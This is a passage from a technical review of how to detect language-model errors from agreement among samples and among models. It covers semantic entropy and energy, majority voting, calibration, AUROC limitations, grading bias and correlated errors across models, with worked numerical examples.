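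Chakrabarti also used the stronger model to adjust the first model's probabilities as it wrote, reducing the variance of δ while keeping its average fixed. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. For four of the models, the test used only about 20 texts each, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. Chakrabarti describes the reduction as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, because a practical system would have to work without the stronger model.

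In a further test, Chakrabarti applied the correction only between two consecutive false claims, which prevented the second false claim in 21% to 60% of cases. But Chakrabarti had selected these cases because the second claim was false, so letting the model continue again without the correction would probably have removed some of the errors too. The 8-billion-parameter model's next claim after a false one was supported about half the time, while the correction prevented only 33% to 39% of its second errors. Because the test didn't compare the correction with uncorrected repeats, it is weak evidence that the risk caused the later mistakes.

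### Using raw scores to separate unanimous answers

Semantic entropy gives every unanimous set of answers the same score. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, try to tell such sets apart by using the raw token scores, or logits, that a model computes before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion is

p(x) = e^z(x) / Σ e^z,

where z(x) is the logit of token x and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the result. If there are two possible tokens, logits of 12 and 10 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the size of the logits is informative, because models tend to produce higher logits for the kinds of input they have trained on extensively.

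Their method samples n answers and clusters them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The uncertainty of a cluster C is then

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ (1/Tᵢ) Σ z(xᵢₜ),

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i and xᵢₜ is its token at position t. The inner sum covers the tokens of one answer, and the outer sum covers the answers in the cluster. In words, the method averages the logits within each answer, adds up these averages over the cluster, divides by the total number of samples and reverses the sign.

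Suppose a model's sampled answers all agree on each of two questions, with an average logit of 20 for the first and 14 for the second. The semantic entropy is zero for both, but U is −20 for the first and −14 for the second, so the second answer counts as less certain. U also depends on the size of the cluster, so if only six of ten answers to the first question agreed, with the same average logit, U for that cluster would be −12.

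Ma and colleagues tested two models on factual questions in Chinese and on TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROC for all questions and for those where every sample had the same meaning:

| Model and questions | All: entropy | All: energy | Unanimous: entropy | Unanimous: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
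| ERNIE 21B, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy scores exactly 0.5 on unanimous answers because they all have the same entropy. Semantic energy raises this to between 0.59 and 0.67, so the logits contain information that clustering discards. The improvement matters because between 14% and 44% of the unanimous answers were wrong. But if we pair each right unanimous answer with each wrong one, semantic energy still fails to rate the right one as more certain in at least a third of the pairs.

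It is also unclear what a logit's size means. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training doesn't directly determine the logits' overall level. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like a measure of confidence only because of side effects of how developers initialise and regularise the network. An energy of −14 might therefore mean something different in another model.

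Semantic energy uses more than the answer distribution, but it still depends only on the model and the question, so it too would stay the same when the town changed mayors. The method should work best when a model repeats a guess about an unfamiliar subject. It is less likely to catch a misconception that was common in the training text, because the model was trained to predict it many times. Ma and colleagues didn't test the method on TruthfulQA, so the size of this weakness is unknown.

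### Asking the question in other words

Another approach is to word the same question in several ways and compare the answers. SAC3, a method published in 2023, looks for disagreement between answers to different wordings as well as among answers to the same wording.

The hydrochloric acid example shows why this can help. Five samples with the plain prompt would probably all be "hydrogen chloride", and five with the child's introduction would probably all be "hydrogen gas". Each set would have zero entropy, but the ten samples together would have an entropy of 0.69 nats. The user would learn that something is wrong, but not which answer to believe. In the experiment, the plain prompt gave the right answer because the researchers had selected questions that the model answered correctly in that format, but a user doesn't know in advance which wording is misleading.

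The HACK study gives indirect evidence of how often a second prompt would help. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of natural prompts on Natural Questions, using semantic entropy to measure certainty. Among questions whose answers the model knew but that led to a confident error with at least one of the two prompts, 13% to 27% did so with both. For equally large random sets of errors, the overlap was 4% to 10%. Most confident errors therefore depended on the prompt, but they recurred with both prompts more often than chance would predict.

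These figures probably make rewording look more effective than it is. The researchers changed only the text around the question, and an error that was no longer confident with the second prompt could have been the same error with slightly lower certainty. They also left out every question that the model got wrong all six times in the plain format, which was about 30% of TriviaQA and more than 60% of Natural Questions. Those would include any question that the model always answers with the same misconception.

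Rewording the question can't reveal such a misconception. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" to both "What is Australia's capital?" and "Which city is the capital of Australia?" Asking where the Australian parliament meets might produce "Canberra" and expose a contradiction, but that question is about a different fact, so it helps only if the model has learned that fact correctly and someone thinks to ask about it.

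## How often agreement among samples goes with a correct answer

Unanimous answers can be wrong, as when a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital. How often this happens varies widely across studies. In some, the level of agreement is close to the chance that the answer is right, while in others nearly half of the answers with high agreement are wrong.

### Choosing the most common answer

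Self-consistency, the voting method that Zhou and colleagues analysed, is the best-known practical success of using agreement among samples. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had models reason through each question 40 times and took the most common final answer. They expected voting to help because several lines of reasoning often reach the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

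In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question asks how far he rode between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 with greedy decoding, but two sampled answers gave the correct 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other subtracted 20 from 45, the mile of the second stop.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy also rose with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, so Wang, Wei and colleagues suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

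The gains from voting have since become much smaller. *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that taking up to 20 samples from Gemini 2.5 models improved accuracy by only 0.4% on HotpotQA and 1.6% on competition mathematics problems. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a 2026 ICML paper, found that polling models usually did not make answers more truthful on question-answering and forecasting tasks where answers can't easily be checked.

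Voting also makes some answers worse, because it favours whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The majority of 11 samples is right 92% of the time if each sample has a 70% chance of being right, but only 8% of the time if each has a 30% chance.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting among samples on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for a small Qwen model and 66% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few problems improved a lot. Althoubi found that when some samples were right, but fewer than half, voting chose the right answer on only 9.8% of problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others.

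A high level of agreement could prove an answer right if wrong answers were always spread out enough. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) supposes that no single wrong answer ever takes more than 1/L of the total probability the model gives to wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so any answer that does must be right. If L is 3, an answer with a probability above one third must be right. If L is 1, as when every wrong answer is "Sydney", even unanimous agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right.

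On problems where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. But half of these problems had more concentrated errors than the median, so a wrong answer could still pass the threshold. Calculating L also requires knowing which answers are wrong.

### When agreement matches the chance of being right

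Voting works if the right answer comes first by any margin. Calibration is a stricter requirement: when the largest meaning cluster has 70% of the probability, its answer should be right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that ordinary training can produce this property even though nobody trains for it. Their argument concerns base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, and it has three steps:

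1. Training reduces the model's loss, which is −log of the probability it gives to the real text. Suppose that when the top cluster has a probability of 70%, its answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering this probability to 60% and raising the others in proportion would reduce the average loss on these questions by about 0.02 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.
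2. They assume that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn.
3. A model writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can tell how likely it is to end up in the top cluster before it has written the answer. If it can, the adjustment is easy.

Only the first step has a full proof. For the other two, the paper proves weaker versions and tests the conclusion by experiment.

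In this argument, the training text serves as the answer key, so the answer distribution can contain information about the truth even though nobody has labelled the model's answers. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration to break down on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions and do not resemble typical training text.

One study ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. The small models answered fewer questions correctly, but their answers also agreed less often.

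If a model were perfectly calibrated, answers with a probability of 1 would always be right. Unanimous samples would then be strong evidence of truth, though not proof, since an answer with a probability of 0.98 is also quite likely to come up 50 times in a row.

This does not carry over to most chatbots, because their developers train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The instruction-tuned models in these tests were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The argument still applies to imitation training, which uses the same kind of loss as the original training, but not to DPO,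 which uses a different kind.

Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on the mathematics problems. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems. A model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning, so the third step of the argument fails.

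To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where these predictions were more accurate. The test doesn't require correct answers, but it would also give the same result before and after the town changed mayors, so it can't certify agreement without labels.

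### A test with 265,000 answers

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied agreement on much harder questions. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

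Each participant compared gpt-4.1-nano with gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1-mini with gpt-4.1, or gpt-4.1-mini's direct answers with its step-by-step ones. Participants wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. An entry is one participant's 50 samples for one question under one condition. There were 5,300 entries, or 265,000 samples, but only 394 different questions, because several participants tested each question.

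For every entry, Ding calculated the share of samples that gave the most common answer and checked whether that answer was right. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares rankings on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was positive for both sides of all three comparisons on both question sets. These 12 correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The table gives some of the results on GPQA, with the direct answers of gpt-4.1-mini taken from its comparison with gpt-4.1:

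| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Correlation | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

Samples from the largest model, gpt-4.1, agreed most often, but its answers were slightly less accurate than those of gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of gpt-4.1's entries, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those. It was wrong in about two thirds of the remaining entries, so high agreement was some evidence that an answer was correct, but far too little to justify accepting it.

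These percentages count entries, so a question that several participants tested counts several times. Ding also counted each question once, using a stricter definition of "confidently wrong" that required agreement of at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples to be right. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested the question, and on 50% it was confidently wrong for at least one.

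The overconfidence fits what Nakkiran and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models, and Ding also suggests post-training as a possible cause. But all three models were post-trained, so post-training alone does not explain why gpt-4.1 did worse than gpt-4.1-mini.

Some of the agreement also came from the position of the multiple-choice options rather than their content. When Ding put the options for 48 questions in different orders, gpt-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions.

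These OpenAI models are not reasoning models, and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. A smaller test covered three newer Claude models that reason before answering, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such answers were wrong, and the correlation was 0.74, higher than for any of the OpenAI models.

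Agreement was more useful for saving computation. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples without making more errors. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model worked less well. The best version of this method reached 36% accuracy, while gpt-4.1-mini alone reached 40%.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found that even near-unanimous answers could change between participants. They looked at 70 cases in which at least 98% of gpt-4.1-mini's samples for a GPQA question agreed in one participant's test. In 17% of these cases, another participant's test produced a different most common answer, so at least one of the two answers was wrong.

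### How a good AUROC can hide confident errors

Most of the studies described earlier report AUROC, and the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy is a good result by this measure. But two systems with the same AUROC can make very different numbers of confident errors. Suppose two systems each give 1,000 answers, 700 right and 300 wrong, and that entropy is always either zero or a single high value.

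| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, zero entropy | 650 | 440 |
| Wrong, zero entropy | 100 | 10 |
| Right, high entropy | 50 | 260 |
| Wrong, high entropy | 200 | 290 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong among zero-entropy answers | 13.3% | 2.2% |

System A's 300 wrong answers and 700 right answers form 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in 200 × 650 = 130,000 pairs, and the right answer has the higher entropy in 100 × 50 = 5,000. The remaining 75,000 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (130,000 + 37,500)/210,000, or 0.80.

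A third of system A's errors, 100 answers, have zero entropy, and so do 650 correct answers. Any entropy threshold accepts or rejects all 750 together, so it cannot separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Ranking the high-entropy answers perfectly would raise the AUROC only to 0.82 and would leave the same 100 errors undetected.

System B has the same AUROC as system A but only ten unanimous errors. However, it also flags 260 correct answers, compared with 50 for system A. A hospital might prefer B and a trivia app might prefer A, but neither could choose between them by AUROC.

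Real models also sometimes give the same wrong answer in every sample. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tested LLaMA 3 8B on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.705, and for about 12% of the wrong answers, all ten samples were identical. The share of wrong answers with zero semantic entropy is probably higher, since differently worded samples can have the same meaning.

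In a more extreme case from Ding's data, according to Zhang and colleagues, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in all 50 samples for 227 of its 450 GPQA entries, and 41% of these unanimous answers were wrong. These errors made up about 40% of all its wrong majority answers. The AUROC of 0.607 shows that agreement was a weak predictor of correctness, but a reader could not calculate the 41% error rate from it.

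Li and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training the model on several differently worded versions of each right answer, which made its wrong answers vary more in meaning. On SQuAD, this raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.749, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.720. On a set of Google queries, however, ordinary fine-tuning did better, with 0.745 against 0.711.

### Measuring the errors that matter

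The most direct way to report confident errors is to give the error rate among unanimous answers, together with the share of questions that have them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) does this for medical questions with eight samples each:

| Question set | Unanimous questions | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

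On MedQA, the error rate is almost the same as system A's. On MedXpertQA, nearly four out of five unanimous answers were wrong, so a user who learned from MedQA to trust unanimity would be badly misled. The error rate also depends on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers.

*Position* attributes the high AUROC values in this field to easy cases and proposes a different measure, borrowed from privacy research. The measure is the share of errors that the score detects while keeping false alarms below a strict limit, such as 0.1% of right answers. This suits a system whose users would soon ignore frequent warnings. It requires a lot of data, because with 1,000 right answers or fewer, a single false alarm breaks the 0.1% limit.

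*Position* recommends the measure for finding confident errors, but it is a poor guide to them. With a limit of 1%, each imaginary system is allowed seven false alarms. If each flags high-entropy answers at random until it reaches seven, system A catches about 28 errors and system B about eight. System A looks much better, yet it has ten times as many unanimous errors as system B. A user who accepts unanimous answers needs to know whether those answers are right, but a strict limit on false alarms only tests whether the most uncertain answers are wrong.

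*Position* also argues that researchers should report results over a range of settings, not just the best one. As the temperature approaches zero, for example, all the samples become the same, and the AUROC of any score based on their differences falls to 0.5.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these measures depend on judging which answers are correct. For open-ended questions, researchers usually have a program judge this, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Early work on semantic entropy counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. The usual formula combines these two proportions, 1 and 1/6, into a score of 0.29. This is below the threshold,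 so a correct answer counts as wrong because it is long.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method of judging correctness can favour some uncertainty scores over others. A score based on the probability of a whole answer rates long answers as uncertain. If the judge also tends to mark long answers wrong, the score appears to detect errors when it is only detecting length. The paper proves that any bias shared by the judge and the score distorts the AUROC rankings. In tests of seven ways of judging correctness, language-model judges were the least biased by length.

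Other kinds of mistake can make a score look worse or better than it is. The table applies two imaginary faulty judges to system A:

| Judge | AUROC | Wrong among zero-entropy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Wrong about a random 10% of answers | 0.72 | 20.7% |
| Accepts half of the unanimous errors | 0.87 | 6.7% |

Random grading mistakes lower the AUROC and raise the apparent error rate, because there are more right answers than wrong ones to mismark. The third judge is more dangerous because it accepts 50 of the 100 confident errors, which makes system A look better on both measures. Such a judge might be a language model that has learned the same false claims as the model it is judging.

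*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also found that researchers could improve a chosen uncertainty method's ranking by picking a favourable judge of correctness. Judges based on word overlap disagreed substantially with each other and with language-model judges. The paper used the average of several language-model judges as its reference. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's errors, but not of errors they all share.

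Answer keys written by people contain errors too. Ding reports that a minority of GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that models consistently answered differently from the key. If the key is wrong, a correct answer given by every sample counts as a confident error, so the true figure for gpt-4.1 may be somewhat below 48%.

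## Agreement among different models

Sampling one model ten times to check its answer is like Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the same newspaper to check a story. Asking a model from another company is more like buying a different newspaper. For example, one model might always name G12D as the target of sotorasib, while another always names G12C. Each model's answers have zero entropy, but comparing them shows that at least one model is wrong.

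Comparing two models works because the second adds information that the first lacks. In the example of the town that changed mayors, a model with more recent training data would name the new mayor. But two models with older data would both name the old one, so a score based on several models can also stay the same when the truth changes. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they often make the same mistakes.

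### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a group is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to *Jury Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies to a majority vote between two options, such as guilty or innocent. Its simplest form assumes that voters err independently and that each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. The chance that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the group grows.

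Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a version with numbers. For an odd number of voters n, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is wrong at most about twice in a billion votes, but the majority is almost certain to be wrong if each voter is right only 40% of the time.

The independence assumption is very demanding. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that it requires the facts themselves to be the latest common cause of the votes. Jurors in a trial all hear the same evidence rather than seeing the crime, so if that evidence is misleading, many of them will go wrong together. Models from several companies can likewise learn the same mistake from web text, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

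### The limit when voters share a cause of error

Aksu models this by letting the voters' accuracy depend on a shared circumstance S, such as the question and the text available about it. Given S, the voters are independent and each is right with probability p(S). As the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Even with unlimited voters, the majority is therefore wrong on every question where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

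Suppose voters are right with probability 0.9 on 80% of questions and 0.2 on the other 20%. One voter is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time. The table compares majorities of these voters with majorities of voters who have the same average accuracy but err independently:

| Voters | Shared cause of error | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| 11 | 80.2% | 97.2% |
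| Unlimited | 80.0% | 100% |

Almost all the gain comes from the first three voters. Eleven voters do slightly better than an unlimited number, because a small group occasionally gets a misleading question right by luck.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a working paper also called *Jury Theorems*, describe a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. The example shows how it can arise. The votes are independent for any one question, but the voters may be worse than chance on it. Averaged over all questions, the voters are much better than chance, but their votes are no longer independent.

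Aksu also calculates how many independent voters would have a vote share that varies as much as a group's. If the correlation between two voters' errors is γ, then n voters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/γ. In the example, γ is 0.43, so even a million voters are equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. Real models' errors can be similarly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

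### How similar different models' mistakes are

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) compared repeated samples from the same model with samples from different models. They collected 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to TruthfulQA questions.

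The analysis assumes that each vote depends on whether a hidden score passes a cut-off. The latent error correlation is the correlation between two voters' hidden scores. At 0 their errors are independent, and at 1 two voters with the same error rate make exactly the same errors. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated samples from one model, and taking the majority of three such samples brought almost no improvement. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, the average was about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. A second model is therefore much more informative than a second sample, but its errors are still far from independent of the first model's.

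If p is the accuracy of one voter and ρ the latent correlation, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error rate falls only from 20% to about 14%. Over the range of correlations that Li and Hai measured for these pairs, between 21% and 90% of a single voter's errors would remain.

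Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly known connection. It also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

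Even when diversity lowers the correlation, it may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

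Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, not between hidden scores. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar fall in correlation when they paired models from different families. They used probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. The correlation also fell with another type, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

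They also show how to prove some shared errors without labelled answers. Each model separately judges two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. The check can therefore prove that errors exist, but passing it doesn't prove that an answer is true.

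### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

A low correlation between every pair of models doesn't guarantee that a vote among them will work. Consider two panels of three models, X, Y and Z, and four equally common types of question:

| Question type | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | None |
| 2 | X | Y and Z |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | X and Y |

In both panels, each model is wrong half the time, and the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. Yet the majority is right on 75% of questions in panel A and 25% in panel B.

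*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models are wrong together. That rate sets a ceiling on the accuracy of any method that chooses one of the models' answers. In panel A the ceiling is 75%, which majority voting reaches. In panel B it is 100%, but reaching it would require knowing which model to trust on each question.

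Chen tested 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, but this estimate is rough because it represents only 17 problems. In a separate test on GPQA science questions without answer options, every model tested was wrong on the same 12.7%.

### Two tests in which voting disappointed

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. The paper also appeared at ICML as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The researchers drew 25 samples per question from each of five models at each of two temperatures, and tested votes both within each model and pooled across all five.

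The study compared five rules for choosing an answer. Three of them take the majority answer, take the most confident answer, or weight votes by the model's stated confidence. A fourth weights votes by the model's prediction of how popular the answer would be. The fifth, called "surprisingly popular", chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say "yes", but on average they expect 92% to say so. "No" then gets 20% of the votes instead of the expected 8%, so the rule correctly chooses "no". The rule needs a minority who know the truth and expect the majority to get it wrong.

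No rule consistently beat the average single answer. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, a majority vote raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, but on expert questions it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 11.7% to 8.7%. There were only 35 expert questions and 100 in each of the other sets, so the study could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points. On questions about future events, all the methods performed at chance. The jury theorem predicts this when voters have no relevant knowledge, so the result doesn't show that voting fails to use knowledge the models have.

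Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The models' choices matched more often than chance, with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of up to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score allows for models that favour the same letter overall, so some models must have reacted similarly to the strings themselves, which shared factual knowledge can't explain. But choosing an arbitrary letter is very different from making a factual error, so the test doesn't show how many factual errors have the same cause.

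*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

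Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help", but this depends on the comparison. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so it would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best. They also describe the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answer. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of what the models know.

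### When different models catch each other's errors

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results, mainly on reasoning problems. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Four models, including Qwen itself, then solved the problem once each without seeing those solutions, and their most common answer determined which solution to select. Liu compared this with a vote among Qwen's own solutions and with four reward models, which are models trained to score solutions:

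| Question set | Qwen's own vote | Panel | Best reward model | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 32.3% | 53.0% |

On MATH-500 and GPQA, the panel did significantly better than three of the four reward models, but its lead over the best one could be due to chance. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain over Qwen's own vote is six problems. The GPQA scores are surprisingly low. The small gpt-4.1-nano got 40% of GPQA questions right in Ding's data, so Liu's settings or grading may have lowered these larger models' scores.

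On AIME 2024, different models beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, even with equal panel sizes and average accuracy. The panel's advantage therefore did not come only from adding stronger models.

Disagreement between models can also signal, without a vote, that an answer may be wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared each model's answers with those of other models of similar size. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones differed significantly more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. This extra signal was most useful for tasks with a single correct answer.

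In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use a check that needs less computation: a second model reads the answer and computes how improbable its words are. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. They note that semantic entropy can achieve a higher AUROC but needs far more computation.

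### Why the results differ

One reason is the number of possible answers. In a yes-or-no vote, every wrong voter supports the same wrong answer. With more options, the right answer only needs more votes than any other. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can then succeed even if fewer than half of the votes are right. In the earlier example, voters were right with probability 0.2 on the misleading questions. If their wrong votes were spread evenly over eight wrong answers, each would get 10% of the votes, and a vote with unlimited voters would choose the right answer every time.

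Scattered errors also make a unanimous mistake less likely. Liu calculates this risk by multiplying the chance that all M models are wrong by s^M, where s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. Four voters from the example are all wrong on 8.2% of questions. If s is 1, they agree on the same wrong answer on all of those questions, but if s is 0.5, they do so on only 0.5% of all questions.

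But models that fail a mathematics problem don't always give different wrong answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed a problem from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Liu's panel was unanimously wrong on only 0.4% of MATH-500, probably in large part because its models rarely failed these problems.

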